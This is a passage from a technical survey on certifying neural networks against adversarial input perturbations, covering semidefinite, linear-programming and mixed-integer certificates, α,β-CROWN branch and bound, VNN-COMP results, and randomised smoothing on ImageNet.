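where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of M after subtracting c from its diagonal, or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative. The first term holds because the diagonal of P adds up to at most D, and the second because each diagonal entry lies between 0 and 1. Nothing in the argument requires c to be a good choice. A poor c gives a higher bound, but a quarter of the right-hand side is always a valid limit on the slope. For the two-unit detector, setting every cₖ to zero gives a slope bound of 3.06 and a radius of 0.163,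 while the best c gives 2.41 and 0.207.

This makes the bound practical to train. Raghunathan and colleagues add the right-hand side for each pair of classes to the usual classification loss and adjust c together with the network's weights. The main computation is finding the top eigenvector of a matrix. To save time, they pick one digit at random at each training step and update only the nine pairs that include it. Every step yields a valid certificate, and the one at the end of training was almost as good as the one from solving the semidefinite programs fully.

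They also argue that it is safer to train a network to minimize an upper bound on the loss than to minimize the loss under an attack. An attack underestimates the loss where it works badly, so training can produce a network that resists that attack but is vulnerable to others. Training on an upper bound tends to avoid networks for which the bound is loose, because their loss is overestimated.

The paper's PGD attack with five random restarts produced an error of 15% or 16% on the finished network (the text gives both figures). An adversarially trained network of the same size had a lower error under attack, 11%, but its semidefinite bound was far above that.

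### A linear program at the same budget

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, developed a certificate at about the same time that relaxes each ReLU separately. Suppose the certifier has shown that a unit's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The unit's output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

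These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. If a unit's input can't change sign, the unit is linear and needs no relaxation. Replacing each remaining ReLU with its triangle makes finding the lowest margin a linear program.

Solving a linear program for every image and wrong class would be too slow for training, so Wong and Kolter also use the dual. They show that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network gives a valid dual solution, and therefore a valid bound. Similar passes compute l and u one layer at a time. Unlike the first semidefinite certificate, the method works for networks of any depth, including convolutional networks.

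At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, a convolutional network trained against the bound had a clean error of 1.80%, an error of 4.11% under PGD and a certified error of 5.82%. An ordinary network of the same design had a clean error of 1.07%, but its error under PGD was 81.68% and its certified bound was 100%. Training against the bound took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

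Most of the difference between 5.82% and 35% comes from the networks, since Wong and Kolter's is deeper and convolutional. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network with the same 500 hidden units on the linear-programming bound and gave it to Raghunathan and colleagues.

| Training method, 500 hidden units | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
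| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained for the other bound. Attacks and certificates place the true worst-case error between 22% and 26% for the network trained on linear programs, and between 15% and 35% for the other network, so we can't rank the two networks from these figures.

### Exact search with one binary variable per unit

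Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, removed the relaxation altogether. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each ReLU with input x between l and u, they add a variable a that is either 0 or 1 and require

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

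If a = 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0, and the first then requires x ≤ 0. If a = 1, the first and last constraints force y to equal x, and the second then requires x ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. If a could also take values between 0 and 1, they would describe Wong and Kolter's triangle, so the triangle is loose only because it allows fractional values of a.

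The solver then looks for an image within the budget, with pixel values between 0 and 1, on which some wrong class scores higher than the right one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate. The number of combinations of the binary variables doubles with each added unit, but branch and bound lets the solver rule out many at once.

The two-unit detector has only four combinations. The table compares the methods at the same input as before. At a budget of 0.22, no attack succeeds, but only the exact method can prove it.

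| Method | Lower bound on the score at ε = 0.22 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.24 | 0.125 |
| Linear program, one backward pass | −0.04 | 0.205 |
| Semidefinite slope bound | −0.03 | 0.207 |
| Linear program, solved fully | −0.02 | 0.211 |
| Mixed-integer program | 0.06 | 0.25 |

On real networks, the running time depends mostly on how many units can change sign within the budget, because only these need a binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick interval bounds for every unit and use slower linear programs only where the sign is still undecided. Wong and Kolter's convolutional network has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 stayed undecided, and each image took 3.5 seconds. The semidefinite-trained network has only 500 ReLUs, but 298 stayed undecided, and each image took 312 seconds. The solver could rule out most wrong classes in advance for the convolutional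 network but none for the semidefinite-trained one.

### Separating weak models from loose proofs

Tjeng and colleagues ran the solver for up to 20 minutes per image on published networks and on others they trained themselves. In the table, "small" and "large" refer to two convolutional designs. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Network and budget | Clean | PGD | Exact solver, attacks found | Exact solver, certified | Best earlier certified bound |
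|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear-program training, small, 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| MNIST, linear-program training, large, 0.1 | 1.19 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 4.45 |
| MNIST, adversarial training, two layers of 200 units, 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 9.74 | 15.41 |
| MNIST, semidefinite training, 500 units, 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 34.77 |
| MNIST, linear-program training, small, 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
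| MNIST, linear-program training, large, 0.3 | 11.16 | 19.70 | 24.12 | 24.19 | 41.98 |
| MNIST, linear-program training, small, 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 48.98 | 62.49 |
| CIFAR-10, linear-program training, small, 2/255 | 39.14 | 48.23 | 49.84 | 50.20 | 53.59 |
| CIFAR-10, linear-program training, residual network, 8/255 | 72.93 | 76.52 | 77.29 | 77.60 | 78.52 |

For Wong and Kolter's network in the first row, the solver settled every test image, so the worst-case error is exactly 4.38%. The published bound of 5.82% therefore consists of 1.89 points of ordinary mistakes, 2.49 points of vulnerability to attack and 1.44 points of slack in the proof. A certified error combines all three without showing their proportions. Separating them requires an attack that reaches the bound or a solver that settles each image. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to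 Adversarial Examples* (2020) reserves "exact" for certificates that come with a matching adversarial example.

The slack in the bounds can even reverse the ranking of two networks. At a budget of 0.3, the earlier error bounds are 41.98% for the large network and 35.03% for the small one, so the large network looks less robust. The exact solver shows that it is more robust, with a worst-case error of at most 24.19%, against 25.79% for the small one.

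Attack results can be just as misleading. At a budget of 0.4, PGD found an error of 39.22%, almost ten points too low, while the earlier certificate was 13.5 points too high. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD mostly misses images whose nearest adversarial example is near the edge of the budget. They point out that a network with many such images would look robust under PGD without being robust.

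The guaranteed budget for a target rate has the same slack. On small MNIST networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with the best certified lower bound. Under L∞, the lower bound was on average less than half the exact distance.

Exact search did worst on the semidefinite-trained network. It lowered the certified error only from 34.77% to 30.81%, because the solver ran out of time on 16.45% of the images. The original semidefinite method had already certified 372 of those images, so the two proofs together lower the bound to 27.09%. The solver's attacks give an error of at least 14.36%, and the true error could still be almost twice that. Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD figure is slightly higher than 14.36%, but it may include images with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which their threat model does not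 rule out.

An experiment with a simplified copy of this network suggests that much of the remaining gap is slack. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the second-layer weights to zero, and rescaled the rest. The clean error barely changed, at 4.22%, and the solver bounded the worst-case error between 15.03% and 18.26%. Because the copy is a different network, this proves nothing about the original. But an operator could use the copy instead and get a much better guarantee with almost the same clean accuracy.

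### Tighter relaxations and the sizes they handle

Semidefinite programs are a middle option between the fast relaxations and exact search. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) write the ReLU exactly as three conditions, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. They then relax the products of all the inputs and activations, as in the max-cut argument. The triangle relaxation is tighter for a single unit, but the semidefinite bound is usually better for several units because the matrix of products also limits which activations can occur together. The method handles any number of layers and gave tighter certificates even on networks that other researchers had trained for a different bound. However, it requires a new program for each image and wrong class, whereas the earlier certificate needed only 45 for the whole network.

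Semidefinite certification still takes a lot of computation. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) handles all wrong classes in a single program and removes units whose sign can't change. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with nine layers of 100 units, its method certified 25 of 96 correctly classified images at a budget of 0.026, taking 5,896 seconds per image. At that rate, the full MNIST test set would take almost two years on the same 64-core machine. An older semidefinite method certified 41 of the 96 in 559 seconds per image. The new method certified more images than the older one on a network with wider layers (71 out of 100 against 56, at a budget of 0.015). Its main advantage is on data with many classes. On a CIFAR-100 network, which has 100 classes, it took 2,091 seconds per image, while the older method took 72,136 seconds on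 the one image tested.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter relaxation from August 2026. It splits each unit's input into a positive and a negative part, at least one of which is zero. Both parts are nonnegative, so all their products must be too. The standard semidefinite relaxation leaves out this condition, and adding it produces a "doubly non-negative" program. In tests on small networks with random weights, this program gave the same answer as the mixed-integer program in all but two cases.

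These networks were tiny. The main one had two inputs, ten hidden units and one output. In a separate speed test, the direct solver ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven units each, even though the input was fixed. Zhang and colleagues' own method replaces the large matrix with a product of two thin ones, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns. But the smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, and the value of that solution is not a valid bound. They therefore search for a dual solution that proves the result is globally optimal. On the main test network, the method reached the exact answer in 95% of cases.

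The proof step requires a semidefinite program as large as the one the method was meant to avoid, so the full procedure does not yet scale. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

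## Finding the largest budget an input withstands: bisection and branch and bound

The last two sections mostly started from a fixed budget. To get the guaranteed budget for a target rate, we need the largest budget each input withstands. We can find this by bisection with a verifier, provided each call is fast enough.

The leading verifier in public tests is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. According to the team's own description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it computes fast linear bounds on a graphics processor and, when these are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

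### Two lines around each uncertain ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, so the unit may be on or off. Its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of Wong and Kolter's triangle, and at least αz for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier starts at the output with the margin, a weighted sum of the last hidden units. To bound the margin from below, it replaces each uncertain unit with its lower line if the unit's weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the replacement until it reaches the input. The result is a linear function of the pixels that is never above the margin within the budget. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the minimum of this function is its value at the image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its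 coefficients. The verifier computes each unit's range, from l to u, by the same procedure, starting with the earlier layers.

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, worked this out for convolutional networks, including pairs of lines for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Their method takes a similar amount of computation to running the network forward. It was up to 366 times faster than the linear-programming dual from the previous section and gave similar or better bounds.

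The two-unit detector shows how the slope matters. At the input (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.22, the first unit's input x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.14 and 0.74, and the second unit's input x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between −0.24 and 0.64. The upper line of the second unit has a slope of 0.64/0.88 = 8/11, so

score ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) − (8/11)(x₁ + x₂ − 0.26) + 0.4.

The minimum of the right-hand side is −0.24 for α = 0 and −0.06 for α = 1. The best choice is α = 8/11, where x₁ cancels out and the minimum is −0.02, the same value that solving the linear program fully gives. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point.

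### Splitting a unit into its two cases

No attack succeeds on the detector at ε = 0.22, but the bound stays below zero even with the best slope. Branch and bound removes the looseness by treating the second unit's "on" and "off" cases separately. If the unit is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. With α = 1 for the first unit, the score is then at least 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.06 because x₂ is at most 0.42. If the second unit is off, its output is zero and the score is at least 0.4. The score is positive in both cases, so a single split certifies the input.

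The choice of unit affects how many splits the verifier needs. If it splits the first unit instead, the best linear bound in the "on" case is still −0.02, so it has to split again.

Each split also supplies a constraint. When the first unit is on, x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, so the verifier can subtract any nonnegative multiple of x₁ − x₂ from its lower bound and the result is still valid in that case. Subtracting can shrink the coefficients and so raise the minimum. With the first unit's output set to exactly x₁ − x₂, the best multiple, 3/11, raises the minimum from −0.06 to −0.02. The β in the verifier's name refers to these multiples, not to the target rate β.

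On a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open cases, or branches. It closes a branch when its lower bound is positive. If it finds an input within the budget that changes the decision, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits another uncertain unit. Once a branch has no uncertain units left, the network is linear there and the best bound is exact, so with enough time the procedure always reaches an answer.

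α,β-CROWN bounds many branches in parallel, and for small networks it can also use mixed-integer programming. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition from that year that cuts away parts of a branch already known to be safe. On one set of control problems it reduced the running time by more than half. For networks with only a few inputs, it is often better to split the input ranges than the ReLUs.

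### Why some queries time out

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result mentioned in the first section, which Brau and colleagues cite as the reason why much of the field works on incomplete methods. One can see the difficulty by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". We give each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For this condition we add the unit

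ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. For each variable x we also add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Some input makes all these terms zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no known algorithm is.

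Some networks can still be easy. The competition includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems of up to 100 variables in this way, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them in both 2025 and 2026.

Realistic image classifiers can be harder. Konstantin Kaulen trained six certifiable networks and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues list the results. Two of the networks, both CIFAR-10 classifiers for a budget of 2/255, differ only in width.

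| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Worst-case error lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 27.38% and 33.96% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 25.39% and 39.72% |

The wide network has the higher certified error because every timeout counts as an error, but it may be the more robust of the two. The runs that timed out on that network alone took about 400 hours of computing.

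A timeout can make the guaranteed budget smaller than it would otherwise be. If the target error is 35%, the table shows a guaranteed budget of at least 2/255 for the standard network but not for the wide network, whose true error at 2/255 could still be almost ten points below the target. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images timed out on each CIFAR-10 network, so the certified error is close to the true error.

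### Bisection on ε

An input that withstands every attack within some budget also withstands every attack within any smaller budget. The budgets therefore divide into a safe range and an unsafe range, and bisection searches for the boundary between them.

1. Check the decision on the unaltered input. If it is already wrong, the radius is 0. Otherwise, set the lower end of the search to 0.
2. Run an attack and set the upper end to the distance of the closest adversarial example it finds. If it finds none, use the largest budget of interest.
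3. Run the verifier at the midpoint.
4. If the answer is "robust", move the lower end up to the midpoint. If the answer is a counterexample, move the upper end down to the distance of that counterexample. If the answer is "unknown", move the upper end down to the midpoint, but record that no attack is known there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two ends are close enough, then return the lower end.

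Every call at least halves the interval, so ten calls shrink it about a thousandfold.

The two-unit detector from earlier has a true radius of 0.25. If an attack has evaded it by raising x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6, the search starts between 0 and 0.4. The table shows six calls with full branch and bound and six with linear bounds alone, assuming that each counterexample lies at the edge of the budget.

| Call | ε tested, branch and bound | Answer | ε tested, linear bounds alone | Answer |
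|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | robust | 0.2 | robust |
| 2 | 0.3 | counterexample | 0.3 | unknown |
| 3 | 0.25 | counterexample | 0.25 | unknown |
| 4 | 0.225 | robust | 0.225 | unknown |
| 5 | 0.2375 | robust | 0.2125 | unknown |
| 6 | 0.24375 | robust | 0.20625 | robust |

Branch and bound places the radius between 0.24375 and 0.25. The linear bounds certify 0.20625 and the best known attack is at 0.4, so without branch and bound the radius could be anywhere between 0.20625 and 0.4.

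Both returned values are valid because the verifier proved robustness at each. An "unknown" answer can send the search too low, but it can't raise the lower end. A verifier with a time limit may fail at one budget and succeed at a slightly larger one, so bisection can miss the largest provable budget, though the value it returns is still valid. A wrong "robust" answer makes the result invalid, because it moves the lower end above the true radius and the search never goes back below it.

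The attack saves time by identifying unsafe budgets that the verifier can then skip, but it is not part of the proof.

Queries get harder as bisection approaches the true radius, because the worst-case margin there is close to zero and even a slightly loose bound forces more splits. Stopping with a wider interval is often more sensible than spending hours on the last decimal place.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same bisection for linear bounds, where every test is a short formula. The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must recompute them for each ε. The paper also computes a budget that holds with 99.99% probability when the noise is random. This budget was up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case budget on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on large ones. The random-noise budget gives no protection against an attacker, who can choose the perturbation.

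### From single inputs to a target rate

Bisection on each test input gives a lower end that serves as its certified radius. With 1,000 inputs and a target rate of 20%, the detector may miss 200, so the guaranteed budget is the 201st-smallest lower end. If the upper ends come from actual attacks, at least 201 inputs have known attacks at the 201st-smallest upper end, so the error rate there exceeds the target. The true threshold then lies between these two budgets.

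At ten calls per input, this takes 10,000 calls, most of which refine radii too far from the 201st to affect the answer.

If only the target rate matters, running the verifier on the whole dataset at a few values of ε takes less computation. The guaranteed budget is at least the largest tested ε at which no more than 200 inputs remain uncertified. Testing four budgets takes at most 4,000 calls, many of them unnecessary, because an input certified at 0.2 is also certified at 0.1, and an input with a counterexample at 0.1 also has one at 0.2. A run can also stop as soon as 201 inputs have failed certification.

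The drawback is a coarser answer. If the detector meets the target at 0.1 but not at 0.2, these runs guarantee only 0.1, even if 0.19 would have passed. An operator who needs a finer figure can bisect on ε for the whole dataset, testing 0.15 next. This test needs to cover only the inputs certified at 0.1 but not at 0.2, except those with a known counterexample within 0.15.

### How well verifiers do in competition

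VNN-COMP tests verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools.

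In the main track, it solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances in 2025 (95%) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (94%). The percentages aren't comparable because the 2026 track had 24 benchmarks instead of 16 and included several difficult ones that had previously been in a side track. The table shows some of its 2026 results.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per instance | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
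|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
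| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled all 18 instances on VGG-16, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel, but failed on 77 of 200 instances with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds.

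These shares also can't be used to estimate certified accuracy, because the benchmarks exclude some images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain linear bounds can certify, and the transformer benchmark also excludes images on which a strong attack succeeds.

The results of an entry called SuperSimple give a rough idea of what branching adds. SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits a unit. It proved 544 instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of this difference comes from the selection of hard images, and part from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On a set of malware classifiers, however, it proved 120 of the 121 instances that α,β-CROWN did, so branching was almost unnecessary there.

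The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without a wrong answer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### Wrong answers

In 2026, the organisers counted one wrong answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 955 for Agate, a newcomer with a bug in its counterexamples. These totals combine false proofs, which make the certified radius too large, with invalid counterexamples, which stop the search too early and leave a radius that is too small but still safe.

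In the 2025 results for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, a tool called NNV declared 190 of 200 images robust, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 images received both answers. Under the strict scoring rule, NNV lost no points for this and came first on that benchmark. The organisers also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors, and under that rule they marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. Anyone relying on NNV would have reported an uncertified share of 5%, although attacks succeeded on 14.5% of the images. The cause may be NNV's method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

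False proofs are hard to detect on benchmarks without known counterexamples. In 2026, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. That could be a real advance, but a program that always output "robust" would have received the same score. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this problem by hiding counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. In its 2025 version, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, while CORA declared 18 of them robust and NeuralSAT declared 12 robust. In the longer term, the organisers want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

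### How much the training seed matters

Even a correct certificate applies to only one trained network. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They did the same for the task of detecting frost in a NASA dataset of Mars photographs, with a target accuracy of 84%.

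| Dataset and L∞ budget | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so these differences were almost undetectable from clean accuracy. Le and Cao compare the differences with the improvements reported in eleven papers on raising certified robustness. The largest improvement is 9.85 points, and none of the papers reports a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

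That conclusion is probably too strong. Their ten networks had ordinary training, while the eleven papers propose methods to improve certified robustness. The earlier study of tuning found that changing the seed could produce a standard deviation of about half a point in certified training on CIFAR-10 and similar data. A gain of five points would be well outside that range, but many recent gains are smaller than one point.

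The MNIST spread also looks less extreme when we express it as a budget. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 of ε, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in the budget, or about 14%. Where the curve of error against ε is steep, small differences in radius produce large differences in the error bound, and comparing networks at a single ε exaggerates the contrast between them. Some of the spread may also come from how many images the verifier could settle in five minutes rather than from robustness.

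An operator can reasonably pick the best of the ten networks if they then certify it on images not used to choose it. To test whether a seed that did well on some images also did well on others, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' results. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966. On the Mars data it was as low as 0.311, although with ten networks and 50 images per half, chance could explain much of the low correlation. A researcher who wants to show that one training method is better than another needs several seeds for each, and ideally the whole curve of error against ε.

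## Randomised smoothing on ImageNet

Branch and bound works through a network unit by unit, so its running time depends on all the network's internals. Randomised smoothing needs no access to them. It runs the network, here called the base model, on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common class. The size of the majority determines how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the result.

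Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first certified classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs, though with a loose bound. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible bound for Gaussian noise and applied it to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The budget is an L2 distance, and a budget of 1 lets an attacker change 1,000 of these numbers by 8/255 (eight brightness steps) each.

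### The worst base model is a half-space

Suppose a detector flags noisy copies of an input x with probability p, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. An attacker then shifts x by a perturbation δ of length ε. If we know only p about the detector, finding how low the probability of a flag can fall means considering every detector with the same p at x and finding the one that flags noisy copies of x + δ least often.

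The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of the attacked input form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. For this purpose a base model is just the set of points that it flags. The set has to contain a share p of the first cloud, and the worst set contains as little as possible of the second. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

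exp((δ·(z − x) − ε²/2) / σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. To build the worst set, we start with the points where the ratio is lowest, which are those furthest in the opposite direction, and add points until the set holds a share p of the first cloud. The result is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Swapping part of it for points beyond the boundary that hold an equal share of the first cloud would increase the set's share of the second. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on telling two distributions apart.

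Only one dimension now matters. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. In the direction of the attack, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x, and so σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε beyond x + δ. The detector therefore flags a noisy copy of the attacked input with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

This formula does not depend on the architecture or the number of pixels. No better bound is possible from p alone, because the base model could be the half-space itself. For a linear classifier, smoothing does not change any decisions, and the certified radius equals the true radius.

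For other models, the bound can be far too conservative. Suppose the input is a single number and the base model flags everything except values between −0.6 and 0.6. With σ = 1, it flags 55% of the noisy copies of 0 and a larger share at every other input. The majority vote therefore flags every input and no attack can change it, yet the certified radius at 0 is only 0.12.

### Both certificates for one input

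The formula gives both forms of certificate directly. If the detector makes a single noisy decision, an attacker with budget ε can raise its miss probability to at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

To keep the miss probability at or below a target β, the budget may be at most

ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − β)).

Suppose p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, so that Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33. At a budget of 0.5, the detector misses at most 9.2% of the time. The miss rate is guaranteed to stay within a 5% target up to a budget of about 0.34. The majority vote keeps its decision as long as the miss probability stays below one half, so its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), or 1.16.

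| Budget ε | Highest miss probability of a single noisy decision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | flags |
| 0.25 | 3.4% | flags |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | flags |
| 0.75 | 20.4% | flags |
| 1.0 | 37.2% | flags |
| 1.25 | 56.9% | no guarantee |

An attacker can lower Φ⁻¹ of the flag probability by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The lowest value possible at distance ε gives the error bound, and the guaranteed budget is the distance at which this lowest value reaches Φ⁻¹(1 − β).

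The two forms also apply to noise other than Gaussian. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, define the lowest possible probability at a given perturbed input, then the largest radius at which this minimum stays above one half. Replacing one half by 1 − β gives the budget for any other target. Their method divides the input space into regions where the ratio of the two densities is constant, then fills them one after another until they hold a share p. It also works for discrete noise and for budgets that count changed features. Later sections cover smoothing of this kind for watermarks, text and program files.

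Over a whole dataset, single decisions and votes give different curves. Suppose half the inputs have p = 0.99 and the other half p = 0.9, again with σ = 0.5. Their certified radii under the vote are 1.16 and 0.64. At a budget of 0.25, the vote misses nothing, while single decisions could miss up to 12.6% on average. At 0.8, the vote could miss every input in the weaker half, so its bound is 50%, while the bound for single decisions is 42.9%. For single decisions, the guaranteed budget is the ε at which the average bound reaches the target, so it can't be found by sorting the radii.

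A single noisy decision also needs a stronger assumption about the attacker. The detector must draw its noise after the attacker has fixed the input, because an attacker who can predict the noise is attacking an ordinary network. If the attacker can resubmit the same input, a 9.2% chance of a miss per attempt becomes a 62% chance of at least one miss in ten attempts.

Near the edge of the certified radius, the two sides of the vote are almost tied, and a finite number of copies may not settle the winner. Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine abstains in such cases, so an attacker can force abstentions without leaving the radius. An operator can avoid this by certifying a smaller budget. In the example, requiring a flag probability of at least 60% instead of 50% lowers the budget from 1.16 to 1.04. A majority vote over 1,000 copies then goes wrong less than once in a billion times.

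### From votes to a certificate

For a deep network nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in four steps.

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on the true probability of that class.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

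The second step uses fresh copies because the class that wins the first round may have received some of its votes by chance, and counting those votes again would bias the estimate upwards. If the first round picks the wrong class, that class's count in the second round will normally be too low, so the procedure abstains.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is based on the exact binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. If k of n copies receive the class, the limit is the probability at which k or more copies would receive it with a chance of exactly α, here 0.1%. If the true probability were below the limit, a count this high would be even rarer, so the limit exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1% of runs, for any image and network.

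With 1,000 classes the exact theorem is slightly more generous. If the runner-up has probability q, the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

A class with 45% of the votes could then have a positive radius if no other class came close. The algorithm cannot certify such a class because it sets q to 1 − p, which avoids a separate estimate for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues found that the votes against the winner usually go to one other class, so little is lost by this choice.

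These certificates are only probabilistically sound, so a test set can contain a few false ones. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet test images and give a correction for this. With the correction, a measured certified accuracy of 46% implies a true figure of at least 45% on those images, with 99.9% confidence. The small test set causes more uncertainty than the noise does, because the random selection of 500 images can shift a figure of 46% by about four points either way.

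### How the sample count caps the radius

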